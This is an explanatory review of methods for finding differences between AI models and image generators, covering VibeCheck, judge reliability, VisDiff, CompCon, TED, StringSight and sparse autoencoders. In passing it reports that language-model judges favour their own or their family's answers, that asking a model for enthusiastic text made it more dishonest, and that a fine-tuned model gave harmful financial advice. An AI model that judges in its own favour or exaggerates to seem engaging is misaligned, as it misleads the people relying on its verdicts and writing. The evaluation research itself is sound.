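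Two cheaper models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B, act as judges. Each judge reads the prompt, both answers and one axis. It picks the answer that is higher on the axis, or replies that the two are about equal or that the axis doesn't apply. It then repeats the task with the answers in the opposite order. The judge's score is +1 if it picks model A both times, −1 if it picks model B both times, and 0 otherwise. The system averages the two judges' scores and rounds halves away from zero, so scores of +1 and 0 give +1.

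The system drops weak axes, using the tests described below, and trains a simple classifier to predict from the remaining scores which model wrote which answer. The current axes don't explain the pairs that this classifier gets wrong, so in the next round GPT-4o reads those pairs and the existing list and looks for differences that aren't on the list. If the list already has "enthusiasm", for example, GPT-4o might add "use of exclamation points". Dunlap and colleagues ran three rounds in most of their experiments and found that new axes helped little after three to five rounds.

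Rerunning the whole procedure can produce different axes and results. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge this but don't measure the size of the variation. It could be considerable, because each round of suggestions is based on only 20 pairs. An evaluator can run the procedure several times on different samples and trust the axes that recur.

Most of the cost comes from scoring. The largest experiment used 839 prompts, ten axes, two judges and two orders, which required 33,560 judgments in a single round. Dunlap and colleagues chose inexpensive judges to make this feasible, though they say these judges are often wrong. Some later comparison tools reduce the cost of scoring.

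### Three tests of a useful axis

Dunlap and colleagues want a vibe to be well defined, to distinguish the two models, and to relate to users' preferences.

An axis is well defined if different judges apply it in the same way. VibeCheck measures this with *Cohen's kappa*, which discounts the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

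Chance agreement is the sum, over all possible scores, of the share of pairs to which the first judge gives that score times the share to which the second judge gives it. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. VibeCheck drops any axis with a kappa below 0.2.

The *separability score* measures whether one model consistently ranks higher on the axis:

separability = sum of the combined scores ÷ number of prompts

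An axis's score runs from −1, where model B is always higher on the axis, to +1, where model A is always higher. VibeCheck drops axes that score below 0.05. The published lists include axes with negative scores, so the cut-off must apply to the score's absolute value.

Suppose two judges compare chatbots A and B on ten prompts, on the axis from formal to friendly. These scores are invented.

| Prompt | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Combined |
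|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 (each) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 6 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 10 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The judges agree on seven prompts out of ten, so the observed agreement is 0.7. Each judge gives +1 six times, 0 twice and −1 twice, so the chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44. Kappa is (0.7 − 0.44) ÷ (1 − 0.44), or about 0.46. The combined scores contain six +1s and two −1s, which add up to 4, so the separability is 0.4. The axis passes both tests, and A is the friendlier chatbot.

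A separability score determines how accurately someone can guess which model wrote which answer. Someone who always guesses that the friendlier answer came from A, and tosses a coin on ties, will be right on six prompts and, on average, one of the two ties, or 70% of the time. In general the accuracy is (1 + separability) ÷ 2, so at the cut-off of 0.05 it is 52.5%, barely better than a coin toss. With 346 prompts, as in one of VibeCheck's experiments, and no ties, an axis on which the models don't really differ would pass the cut-off by chance, in one direction or the other, about a third of the time, so an evaluator who tries many axes needs a stricter rule.

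The last test uses logistic regression, which gives each axis a weight, adds up the weighted scores and converts the total into a probability. One regression predicts which model wrote which answer, and another predicts which answer the user preferred. VibeCheck measures their success rates, called the *model-matching accuracy* and the *preference prediction accuracy*, on pairs kept out of the training data. It keeps axes that fail to predict preference, because Dunlap and colleagues assume that asking the proposer for useful differences is enough.

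A large weight in the preference regression means that an axis is correlated with winning, but not necessarily that it causes the win. Dunlap and colleagues give the example of a model that seems more engaging. Users may choose its answers because they are accurate, and accurate answers may seem more engaging because they are clearer. Separating the two effects would require rewriting the same answers in more and less engaging styles, keeping the facts constant, and asking people to choose again, which VibeCheck does not do.

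### Judges that follow the order or favor their own kind

VibeCheck queries each judge twice because of *position bias*, the tendency to favor an answer based on its position. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight language models compared pairs of answers on six named dimensions, much as judges score vibes. Swapping the order produced inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average, and 24.4% for the most consistent judge. The rate can be higher when judges must name a winner. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports rates of 24% to 53% across four judges.

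GPT-4o-mini, one of VibeCheck's judges, tends to favor the second answer. In a test on summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), swapping the order changed its verdict on 329 pairs, and on 273 of them it chose whichever summary came second. More capable models tend to show less of this bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 judges by how far the first answer's share of wins departs from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. However, a judge whose verdicts change with the order would still get a perfect score on this measure if it favored the first answer as often as the second.

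VibeCheck loses little by counting a verdict as a tie if it flips when the two outputs are swapped, because such verdicts are about as accurate as chance. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), the four judges matched a reference answer on 60% to 69% of the pairs where their verdict was stable. On the pairs where it flipped, the verdict they gave in the original order matched 47% to 51% of the time.

However, the rule also shrinks real differences. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used judges from four families of open models and found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the order was swapped. They point out that scoring reversed pairs as ties removes the effect of position but also erases any genuine preference on those pairs. The effect they were studying was about three times as large among the stable pairs alone, although those pairs are a selected group and may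 not be typical. Separability scores must shrink in the same way. If a judge flips on half of the pairs, its own average score for an axis can't exceed 0.5, however different the models are. A subtle vibe may therefore miss the cut-off because the judges are inconsistent.

Judges also tend to favor their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors and then rank all eight answers without knowing which model wrote each one. All eight, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. Since every judge ranked the same text, the quality of the answers can't explain the gap.

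Despite its name, self-preference may come largely from a model's inability to recognize wrong answers to questions it got wrong itself, whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. The judges scored the replacement nearly as favorably, which accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured in repeats of earlier experiments. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favored models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and that much of this effect was correlated with how predictable the text was to the judge. Under either explanation, people who use only the verdicts have the same practical problem, because the results favor models that resemble the judge.

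In VibeCheck's best-known experiment, Llama-3-70B is both a judge and one of the models under study. The other judge, GPT-4o-mini, comes from the same company as GPT-4, which is also under study. This should matter little for an axis such as the use of bold type, but on an axis that amounts to praise, such as logical rigor, each judge may favor the model from its own company. These biases would partly cancel, so the experiment is more likely to miss a real difference than to report a false one.

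Swapping the order of the two outputs doesn't help when the judge can't identify the correct answer. In one pair, the question was which way the parabola x = ay² opens if a is negative. GPT-4 correctly answered that it opens to the left, and Llama answered downward. On an axis for technical accuracy, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, favored Llama's answer.

### Checking the list against what people noticed

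Dunlap and colleagues tested VibeCheck on a comparison that people had already made. Guo and colleagues had collected human and ChatGPT answers to about 37,000 questions in English and Chinese, then asked volunteers to browse at least 100 comparisons each and describe what characterized each side. Dunlap and colleagues refer to 200 annotators, but Guo and colleagues report more than 200 pieces of feedback. The only group of volunteers whose size they report had 17 members, so the number of people involved may have been far below 200.

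VibeCheck found eight of the ten differences on the human list, including that ChatGPT is more formal, shows less emotion and writes longer answers, and that people cite more sources.

Some of the matches are loose. Dunlap and colleagues paired "includes disclaimers about advice limitations" with the human observation that ChatGPT refuses questions outside its knowledge, and a model can easily do one without the other. Three of VibeCheck's ten axes matched the single observation that ChatGPT's answers are longer and more detailed, so the merging step had left repeats in the list. GPT-4o's training data may also have included Guo and colleagues' paper, which had been public since January 2023.

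VibeCheck missed that ChatGPT may fabricate facts, such as legal provisions that don't exist, and that it keeps to the literal question, while people drift to other topics and respond to a hidden meaning. VibeCheck's full list has an axis from "focuses strictly on the topic" to irrelevant context, which is close to part of the second difference, but Dunlap and colleagues don't count it. They suspect that GPT-4o misses weaknesses it shares with ChatGPT. A simpler explanation for the missed fabrications is that nobody can recognize an invented law by comparing two answers. Someone has to look it up, which neither the proposer nor the judges can do.

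### Why did people like Llama 3?

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, Llama-3-70B soon ranked close to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although those two models did better on standard benchmarks. This led to speculation that people liked Llama's manner. Dunlap and colleagues ran VibeCheck on 1,678 of these contests, of which Llama had won 50%. They used half of the contests to find the axes and the other half to test them.

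On the ten strongest axes, Llama was more enthusiastic and funnier, used more bold type and other formatting, gave more examples and engaged the user more. GPT-4 and Claude were more formal and commented more on ethics and on the limits of their answers. The judges' agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.32 to 0.64 and was lowest, surprisingly, for the use of personal pronouns, which are easy to count. When a program can count a trait, the count is better evidence than two judges' opinions. Dunlap and colleagues counted "I", "we" and "you" and found them three times as often in Llama's answers.

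Users tended to vote for answers with more formatting, more humor and fewer comments on ethics, all of which favored Llama. Humor and emotional expression were associated with winning on writing and general chat, but with losing on science, technology and math, where logical rigor mattered most. It therefore makes sense for a team to check what kinds of prompts its users send before treating a cheerful tone as an advantage.

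To find out whether discovering the axes was worth the effort, Dunlap and colleagues also tried a predefined list. GPT-4o listed ten common ways chatbots differ, such as formality, conciseness and humor, without seeing any of the answers. This table shows percentages. The last row is how often someone would be right by always picking the side with more wins, calculated from Llama's overall share of wins.

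| Axes | All prompts: model | All prompts: preference | STEM: model | STEM: preference | Writing: model | Writing: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeCheck, one round | 68.7 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 56.0 | 74.1 | 60.6 |
| VibeCheck, three rounds | 80.3 | 59.3 | 68.7 | 57.3 | 77.2 | 62.0 |
| Predefined list | 72.1 | 61.1 | 65.9 | 58.4 | 75.0 | 59.5 |
| Always backing the usual winner | | 50 | | 56 | | 57 |

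VibeCheck's abstract says that its axes predict which model wrote an output with 80% accuracy and human preference with 61%, and its introduction says that they predict preferences better than the predefined list. But the results table, which Dunlap reprints in her dissertation, gives 61.1% preference accuracy for the predefined list and 59.3% for the discovered axes after three rounds. With 839 test pairs, each accuracy has a margin of error of about three points, so the two lists did about equally well. VibeCheck did better on writing and worse on STEM, but those differences could also be due to chance.

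VibeCheck's gain was in telling the models apart, where it beat the predefined list by eight points on the full set of prompts. It was still behind after one round, but its model-matching accuracy rose by almost twelve points between the first round and the third. Preference prediction didn't improve over those rounds. The procedure should produce this pattern, because each new round looks for axes that would identify which model wrote the answers the classifier got wrong, and no step looks for axes that would predict votes. Someone who mainly wants to explain votes could give the proposer the pairs whose votes the regression got wrong, but Dunlap and colleagues didn't try this.

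VibeCheck suits a team that wants to know what is distinctive about a new model before switching to it. For forecasting which model users will like, ten generic axes predict about as well and take almost no effort to write. Both lists predict only about 60% of votes, compared with 50% for a coin toss, so most of what decides a vote remains unexplained. Some of it is presumably correctness and personal taste. Dunlap and colleagues believe that Llama's style explains some of its high ranking. The evidence is consistent with this but doesn't show how large the effect is.

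### Summaries, math problems and captions

Dunlap and colleagues applied VibeCheck to three more tasks, for which they had no human votes. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose the better answer instead, and discarded ties.

| Task | Preferred model | Other model | Share of wins for the preferred model | Model-matching accuracy | Preference prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Command X | TNLG v2 | 71.1% | 71.3% | 61.4% |
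| Math problems | GPT-4o | Llama-3-405B | 76% | 97.1% | 72.8% |
| Image captions | GPT-4V | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80% | 99.1% | 89.0% |

Preferences were predicted more accurately here than on Chatbot Arena, but the comparisons were also more one-sided. Always picking the model that was preferred overall would be right about 71% of the time on summaries and 76% on math, which is more accurate than using the axes. The axes did better than this baseline only on captions. On math, the axes can be used to identify which model wrote an answer almost every time, so the regression may have predicted the winner simply by detecting which answer was GPT-4o's.

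In the news summaries, Cohere's model Command X wrote a clear introduction and conclusion and included specific examples, while TNLG v2 wrote choppy sentences and did neither. The paper prints one pair of summaries, for a prompt that asks for three sentences. TNLG v2 wrote three and Command X wrote four. None of the ten axes for this task covers following instructions, though many users would care more about that than about a strong conclusion.

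For the math problems, Dunlap and colleagues kept only the questions that both models had answered correctly, to reduce the variation that wrong answers would add. This also helps with a weakness they acknowledge in VibeCheck, which is that differences related to accuracy can displace differences of style when one model is much more accurate than the other. An evaluator interested in style should do the same and measure accuracy separately. Llama-3-405B put its solutions under headings such as "Step 1" and overexplained, while GPT-4o wrote briefly and formally. The judges preferred a formal tone and plenty of mathematical notation, and marked down overexplaining. But a judge from a third company would have been a better choice than GPT-4o, which was choosing between its own solutions and a rival's, so some of its 76% share of wins may be self-preference.

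GPT-4V's captions described the mood of a scene and included guesses about people's feelings, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's captions described only what was visible. To save money, Dunlap and colleagues compared the captions without showing the judge the pictures. The judge could reward rich detail but could not check it against the pictures, so GPT-4V's 80% share of wins is little evidence of which model describes images more accurately.

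## Choosing a method for comparing images, instructions and model versions

VibeCheck compares two models' text answers to the same prompts. Comparing images, finding out what one word in an instruction does, and sorting through thousands of transcripts require other tools. For images, Dunlap describes VisDiff and CompCon. For instructions, *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) introduces TED (thesaurus error detector). For transcripts, the main choice is between a language model that lists and groups behaviors, as in the open-source tool StringSight, and a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that turns text into labeled features.

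| Comparison | What the evaluator needs | Method | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two collections of images | The images | VisDiff | Descriptions that fit one collection better |
| Two image generators | The ability to run both on new prompts | CompCon | A visual trait, and the kind of prompt that brings it out in only one generator |
| Words in an instruction | The model's weights | TED | Pairs of words, such as "enthusiastic" and "dishonest", that go together in the model's output but not in people's expectations |
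| Two model versions | Transcripts and a language model | StringSight or similar | Named behaviors and how often each occurs |
| Many models, or repeated analyses of the same texts | Transcripts, a "reader" model and its sparse autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder | Labeled features and how often each occurs |

### Two collections of images

VisDiff adapts the proposer-and-judge scheme of the text-difference papers to pictures.

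1. It draws 20 random images from each collection, and BLIP-2, an image-captioning model, writes a caption for each.
2. GPT-4 reads the captions and lists concepts that seem more common in the first collection. VisDiff repeats these two steps with fresh samples and pools the lists. Three rounds gave the best balance of accuracy and cost.
3. CLIP measures the similarity between each proposed description and every image in both collections. A description's score is the chance that a random image from the first collection matches it better than a random image from the second. A score of 0.5 means that the description is useless, and 1 means that it separates the collections perfectly.
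4. VisDiff drops descriptions whose difference is not statistically significant (a p-value above 0.05) and ranks the rest.

The third step takes little compute because CLIP embeds each image and each description only once. For 50 descriptions and 10,000 images, it computes 10,050 embeddings. A judge would have to answer 500,000 yes-or-no questions, one for each pairing of a description with an image.

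Dunlap tested several designs on pairs of image collections with a known difference. The 50 hardest pairs include salmon sushi versus tuna sushi, and people doing yoga versus people meditating. GPT-4 graded the answers, giving half credit for a partial match.

| Proposer | Ranker | First answer | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 reading captions (VisDiff) | CLIP similarity | 61% | 80% |
| GPT-4V looking at 40 images in one grid | CLIP similarity | 57% | 74% |
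| LLaVA-1.5 looking at the same kind of grid | CLIP similarity | 28% | 43% |
| BLIP-2 given the difference between the average embeddings | CLIP similarity | 12% | 23% |
| GPT-4 reading captions | LLaVA-1.5 answering yes or no about each image | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4 reading captions | Vicuna-1.5 answering yes or no about each caption | 31% | 61% |

With the same proposer, switching from CLIP to yes-or-no judgments lowered the accuracy of the first answer by more than 20 points. Dunlap attributes the drop to the loss of CLIP's graded scores, which allow finer distinctions. The advantage of captions over direct viewing may not last. Dunlap attributes GPT-4V's lower score to the detail lost when 40 pictures are combined in one grid, so a newer model that can take the pictures separately might do better.

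Real collections are rarely this clean. When Dunlap swapped about 30% of the images between the two collections, the score for the first answer fell from 63% to 49%, a modest drop for that much noise.

VisDiff can also describe a model's mistakes. Dunlap took two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and compared the photographs both got wrong with those they got right. One of the top two descriptions was "people interacting with objects". Dunlap then used an object detector to find the photographs with people in them, and the classifiers were 2.7 and 3.6 percentage points less accurate on these. The effect is real but small, and VisDiff's own score would not have shown its size.

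A comparison of two versions of Stable Diffusion used one set of prompts to find differences and a second set to check them. Version 2 produced more vivid colors and, unexpectedly, more pictures with frames or borders. On the second set of prompts, version 2's images had an average color saturation of 97.96, compared with 93.49 for version 1.

VisDiff's main weakness is that it can miss differences that captions omit or CLIP doesn't capture. Captions rarely mention small details, and GPT-4 can't propose a difference that the captions don't mention. MultiMon showed that CLIP also misses some distinctions, such as quantity and negation. If two collections differ only in one of these ways, CLIP will probably score the right description poorly even when GPT-4 proposes it.

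### Two image generators, prompt by prompt

VisDiff can show that one image generator draws more flames than another, but not when. CompCon also looks for the kind of prompt that causes the difference. For example, it found that PixArt tends to add flames when a prompt mentions a strong emotion such as rage, while SDXL-Lightning does not. The flames appear even when the subject has no obvious connection to fire, such as an enraged opera singer or a revolutionary speech.

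CompCon first looks for the visual trait. Each generator makes three pictures per prompt, and CompCon arranges them in a grid with the first generator's above the second's. GPT-4o lists traits that appear more often in the top row. CLIP then checks each trait on all the prompts. A prompt counts as *diverging* if the first generator's pictures match the trait closely enough and match it better than the second generator's by a set margin.

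CompCon then searches for a description of the diverging prompts.

1. GPT-4o reads 25 diverging prompts and 25 others, and describes what only the diverging ones have in common.
2. It writes 25 new prompts that fit the description without mentioning the trait itself.
3. Both generators draw the new prompts, and CLIP decides which of them diverge. The description's score is the share that do, so 10 out of 25 would give 0.4.
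4. The new prompts join the two pools, and GPT-4o writes a revised description. After several rounds, CompCon keeps the description with the highest score.

Nobody knows all the real differences between two generators, so Dunlap built a test with 60 artificial ones. One of these is that calm and peaceful scenes contain neon colors. To create it, a single generator produced each scene twice, once from the plain prompt and once with neon colors added to the prompt. As in the VisDiff tests, a language model graded the answers and gave half credit for partial matches.

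| Method | Visual trait, first answer | Description of the prompts, first answer |
|---|---|---|
| CompCon | 0.60 | 0.64 (0.59 after one round) |
| VisDiff | 0.47 | not applicable |
| Word counts on captions or prompts | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o doing the whole task from captions | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Asking one model to do everything at once almost always failed. The repeated rounds added only 0.05 on average, though Dunlap found them more useful when the right description was narrow. Using GPT-4o cost about $0.50 for finding the traits and $0.02 per trait for each further round, not including the cost of running the two generators.

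These scores probably overstate how well CompCon would work in practice. Dunlap created the differences by naming the trait in the prompt, which makes them more obvious than most natural ones. For real generators, Dunlap set CLIP's thresholds by inspecting the prompts marked as diverging. CLIP sometimes marks a prompt as diverging when both images contain the trait or neither does. The search also rewards a high share of diverging prompts but not breadth, so a narrow description can beat one that covers more of the real pattern.

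Dunlap also ran CompCon on prompts about professions. PixArt drew old men for traditional trades such as wheelwright and cooper more often than SDXL-Lightning did. CompCon would not have reported this pattern if both generators had shown it equally often.

### The words in an instruction

People steer chatbots with words such as "witty", "engaging" and "helpful", and developers use such words in system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message. Some training methods also have a model rewrite its own answers to fit such words, then train it on the results, which can make a word's side effects permanent.

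TED looks for these side effects by building and comparing two thesauruses, which are tables that mark each pair of words as similar, dissimilar or neither. One records how the words affect the model, and the other how people expect them to.

To build the model's table, Jones and colleagues ask the model for, say, an enthusiastic article about cats. They then take the plain request for an article about cats and work out how its embedding would have to change to make the enthusiastic article more likely. The result is a *gradient*, a list of numbers that gives the direction of the steepest increase. They do this for 100 prompts and take the average:

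direction of a word = average gradient of log p(text written with the word | request without the word)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the text, and the gradient is taken with respect to the embedding of the first token of the user's request. Two words count as similar if the cosine similarity of their directions is at least 0.93 for Mistral 7B or 0.98 for Llama 3 8B. They count as dissimilar if it is below −0.1 for Mistral or −0.5 for Llama. The researchers set these limits as strictly as they could while still keeping some pairs.

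For the other table, they asked people, for each pair of words, whether they would expect a request for one to make a text more like the other. Three people judged each pair, and only unanimous answers counted. To save money, they covered only the 1,260 of 27,084 pairs that the model's table marked as similar or dissimilar. They also made a cheaper version in which a language model predicted people's answers.

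The tables can disagree in two ways. In an *unexpected side effect*, the model may treat "enthusiastic" and "dishonest" as similar when people don't expect them to go together. In an *inadequate update*, people may expect "thorough" to make a text more detailed when the model treats the two words as dissimilar. The idea resembles MultiMon's search for colliding captions, applied to the effects of words.

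A clash is only a prediction, so Jones and colleagues tested up to 30 pairs of each kind, using 100 prompts per pair. The model wrote one text with the word and one without it, and GPT-4 judged which was, for example, more dishonest. The baseline used pairs that people found unexpected, without consulting the model's table. These are the average success rates for unexpected side effects, based on the human answers.

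| Task | Model | TED | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing articles, letters and so on | Mistral 7B | 66.5% | 36.6% |
| Writing articles, letters and so on | Llama 3 8B | 79.7% | 48.1% |
| Editing answers to ethical questions | Mistral 7B | 71.0% | 44.0% |
| Editing answers to ethical questions | Llama 3 8B | 85.6% | 43.2% |

The baseline is high enough that a 50% success rate for a pair means little, so the strongest pairs are more informative. On the writing task with Llama, 57% of TED's pairs succeeded at least nine times in ten, compared with 10% of the baseline's. Asking Llama for an enthusiastic article made it more dishonest 97% of the time. One such article, about the James Webb Space Telescope, reported water vapor in the atmosphere of Mars as a possible sign of life. Asking Mistral for witty text made it more disrespectful 98% of the time.

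These percentages measure how often one text seemed even slightly worse than another. An enthusiastic article that exaggerates a little in every paragraph would score 100% for dishonesty even if it contained no lies. GPT-4's judgments match people's fairly well. In a check of 200 examples, all three human raters agreed on three-quarters of them, and GPT-4 agreed with the raters on 97% of those.

The evidence for inadequate updates is much weaker. On the writing task, the average success rates were 29.8% for Mistral and 28.0% for Llama. Judging from the reported figures, these averages cover only about 11 pairs for Mistral and 3 for Llama.

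TED needs a model's weights to calculate gradients, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. Jones and colleagues tried it only on two small models that are now old. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so the model's table can't show when "intelligent" always makes a text engaging but "engaging" doesn't make it intelligent. A developer with access to the weights can easily act on the findings. Jones and colleagues suggest replacing a word that has a bad side effect with a near-synonym, such as "enthusiastic" with "energetic", and the developer can then test the new word in the same way.

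A team without access to a model's weights can run two versions of a prompt many times and compare the outputs. *What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for sets of words that occur together more often in one group of outputs, and leaves it to a person to interpret them. In one test, half the stories in one group and 80% in the other were about male doctors. GPT-4o found this difference with 10 stories per group but could not handle 50 full stories per group. Premise, a data-mining program, missed it with 10 stories per group and found it with 50 to 200. Word patterns work less well for diffuse changes. On a test with formal and informal emails, Premise scored 0.37 on a scale where 1 means finding every planted difference and reporting nothing else, and the other data-mining and counting methods scored 0.

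### Thousands of transcripts

StringSight works on transcripts from one or more models. A language model reads each response and lists its behaviors, such as "provides step-by-step reasoning". StringSight embeds these short descriptions and groups them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters without a preset number of clusters. It then calculates how often each behavior occurs in each model and whether the differences are statistically significant. If the user supplies scores, it calculates which behaviors are associated with high or low ones. It can also compare two models' responses side by side and list only the differences.

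VibeCheck proposes axes from a few dozen pairs, so it can easily miss a behavior that occurs in one response out of a hundred. StringSight analyzes every response or pair, so it is more likely to find rare behaviors, but it needs at least one language model call for each. Its documentation describes the procedure but gives no accuracy figures, so a team should read a sample of transcripts from each cluster before relying on the cluster's name.

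An evaluator can also split each transcript into the user's messages, the model's reasoning and its reply, and have a language model list the features of each part without access to the others. Clustering these features then separates patterns in the model's reasoning, such as discussing whether a scenario is real, from patterns in how it writes its replies.

A sparse autoencoder replaces the listing step with a calculation. Inside a language model, each *token* (a word or part of a word) passes through a series of layers, and at each layer a list of numbers represents it. One number in the list rarely means anything by itself, because the model spreads each concept over many of them. The autoencoder learns to convert this list into a much longer one that is nearly all zeros, and to rebuild the original from it:

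a = σ(Wx + b) and x̂ = W′a + b′

Here, x is the original list, a is the long list and x̂ is the rebuilt one. Training sets W, W′, b and b′, and σ is a simple function that helps keep most entries of a at zero. Training penalizes poor reconstruction and too many active entries. Because few entries are active at a time, each one tends to respond to a single recognizable thing, such as mentions of dogs. To name an entry, a language model reads ten phrases that activate it and ten that don't, then writes a label.

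Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to study the inner workings of the model they are attached to, but Dunlap uses one to analyze text written by other models. The autoencoder, from the company Goodfire, has 65,536 entries and is attached to Llama 3.3 70B, which processes the text. For each document, Dunlap records the highest value each entry reaches on any token. The result is an embedding with named entries, so anyone can see why two documents differ.

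Two models can then be compared mostly by subtracting how often each entry is active in their replies. If an entry labeled "asks a clarifying question" is active in 30% of one model's replies and 10% of another's, the difference is 20 percentage points. Dunlap takes the 200 entries with the largest differences, has a language model improve their labels and summarize them in at most ten statements, and has a judge check each statement against every reply. Grok-4 invited further interaction more often than other leading models of the time (by 46 points) and cleared up ambiguities more often (by 20 points). For example, when a riddle about a carton of eggs ended by asking about a basket, Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle hadn't mentioned one before.

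Dunlap also counted the tokens that each approach used to produce its statements.

| Comparison | Sparse autoencoder | Language model, then a summary | Language model, then clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model against several others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| A fine-tuned model against its base | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| One model with and without a note that it is being tested or deployed | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

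The saving is largest with many models because the autoencoder's embeddings can be reused for every comparison, while the language model has to process the replies again each time. With two models, the saving is closer to a factor of two.

Autoencoders are also better at finding rare combinations. Dunlap hid ten Croatian texts full of emojis among 990 ordinary texts. The autoencoder's features revealed the link between Croatian and emojis, but a language model that read all 1,000 texts found it in only one of ten attempts, each with the texts in a different order.

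An autoencoder can report only features that it has learned and that somebody has labeled. About 4,000 of the 65,536 entries in Goodfire's autoencoder have no published label. Dunlap suggests this may be because the company removed many harmful features, which are the ones a safety team would be looking for. The interface Dunlap used also accepts only 2,048 tokens at a time, far too few for a long session with an AI agent.

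### Clustering against sparse autoencoders

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues published the first direct comparison of the two approaches, *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, in February 2026. They collected both models' answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots, and kept another 500 prompts for testing.

In the language-model pipeline, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between each pair of answers. The pipeline replaces "Model A" and "Model B" with a neutral placeholder so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" are clustered together. HDBSCAN groups the differences, and Gemini summarizes each cluster in one statement. The pipeline attributes the behavior to the model named most often in the cluster's original differences, and drops the cluster if that model's share is below 65%.

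The autoencoder pipeline follows Dunlap's, except that the reader model receives the user's prompt as well as the answer, because "Yes, you should do it" means different things after "Should I help my friend?" and "Should I hurt my friend?"

Gemini 2.5 Flash also serves as the judge. For each statement and each pair of answers, it decides which answer fits the statement better, or that neither does. Kempf and colleagues use five measures:

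- *Frequency* is the share of test pairs on which the judge picks either answer.
- *Accuracy* is the share of those pairs on which it picks the model that the statement names.
- *Interestingness* is a rating from 1 to 5 for how much the difference would matter if it were true, averaged over three language models.
- *Abstraction level* is a similar rating that runs from single tokens to general behavior.
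- *Acceptance rate* is the share of statements that the judge confirms on the data that produced them.

For example, one statement was that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite uses more tables than the stable version. The judge found a difference in 57 of the 500 test pairs (11.4%) and picked the preview version in 55 of those, an accuracy of 96.5%.

Measuring frequency and accuracy separately reveals differences that a combined score hides. VibeCheck's separability score, for example, equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behavior that appears in 10% of pairs and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, but so does one that appears in every pair and is right 55% of the time, which is barely better than guessing.

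The test covered three pairs of models: Qwen 2.5 7B before and after training on risky financial advice, Gemma 2 9B before and after training to assume that the user is a woman, and the two versions of Gemini.

| Measure | Result | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About equal | Both averaged above 87% on Qwen and Gemma. On Gemini, the autoencoder led by 72.3% to 63.4%. |
| Frequency | About equal | On Gemma, the autoencoder led by 61.4% to 48.4%, in a small sample. |
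| Interestingness | About equal | Averages ranged from 1.8 to 2.7. On Qwen, the autoencoder led by 2.71 to 2.24. |
| Abstraction level | Language model higher | Its averages were 3.8 to 4.3, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the autoencoder. |
| Acceptance rate | Language model usually higher | The gap was largest on Gemma. |

A more abstract description is often easier to use, though it isn't always better. The language-model pipeline's description was that the preview version of Gemini uses tables to organize information, while the autoencoder pipeline's was that it uses more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that draw a table. The acceptance rates are somewhat uncertain because Gemini 2.5 Flash both listed the differences and judged them, so it may have favored differences that matched its own interpretation of the text.

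Each pipeline missed something the other found. Only the language-model pipeline reported that Qwen's answers became shorter after its training (they averaged 68 tokens, down from 496). Only the autoencoder pipeline explicitly reported that the preview version of Gemini uses more mathematical notation. A count confirmed this, with equations appearing in 11.1% of answers, up from 5.2%.

Both pipelines found Qwen's harmful advice. The language-model pipeline's statement had perfect accuracy but applied to only 17 of the 500 test pairs (3.4%). Its combined score would be 0.034, below VibeCheck's cut-off of 0.05, so a similar filter would have discarded the most important finding. An evaluator should therefore read the rare, accurate statements before sorting the list by frequency.

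The result favors starting with the simpler method, language-model clustering, which needs only an ordinary API and standard software. An autoencoder needs a suitable reader model and still relies on a language model for labels and summaries. Kempf and colleagues didn't measure cost, but Dunlap's token counts suggest that an autoencoder is worth the extra setup when a team compares many models or repeatedly analyzes the same texts. Dunlap had also found larger differences with the autoencoder than with language models. That advantage mostly disappeared in Kempf and colleagues' comparison, possibly because they used an improved language-model pipeline and different measures.

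Neither pipeline discovered that Gemma had learned to assume its user was a woman. The trained model did make this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding. But a language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to elicit it, and when Kempf and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each of those prompts from both versions, fewer than 7% assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the versions. A larger set of 513 selected prompts gave the same result. A method that reads outputs can't find a behavior that doesn't appear in them, so the choice of prompts can matter more than the choice between clustering and autoencoders. A team worried about a particular behavior should write prompts that could elicit it.

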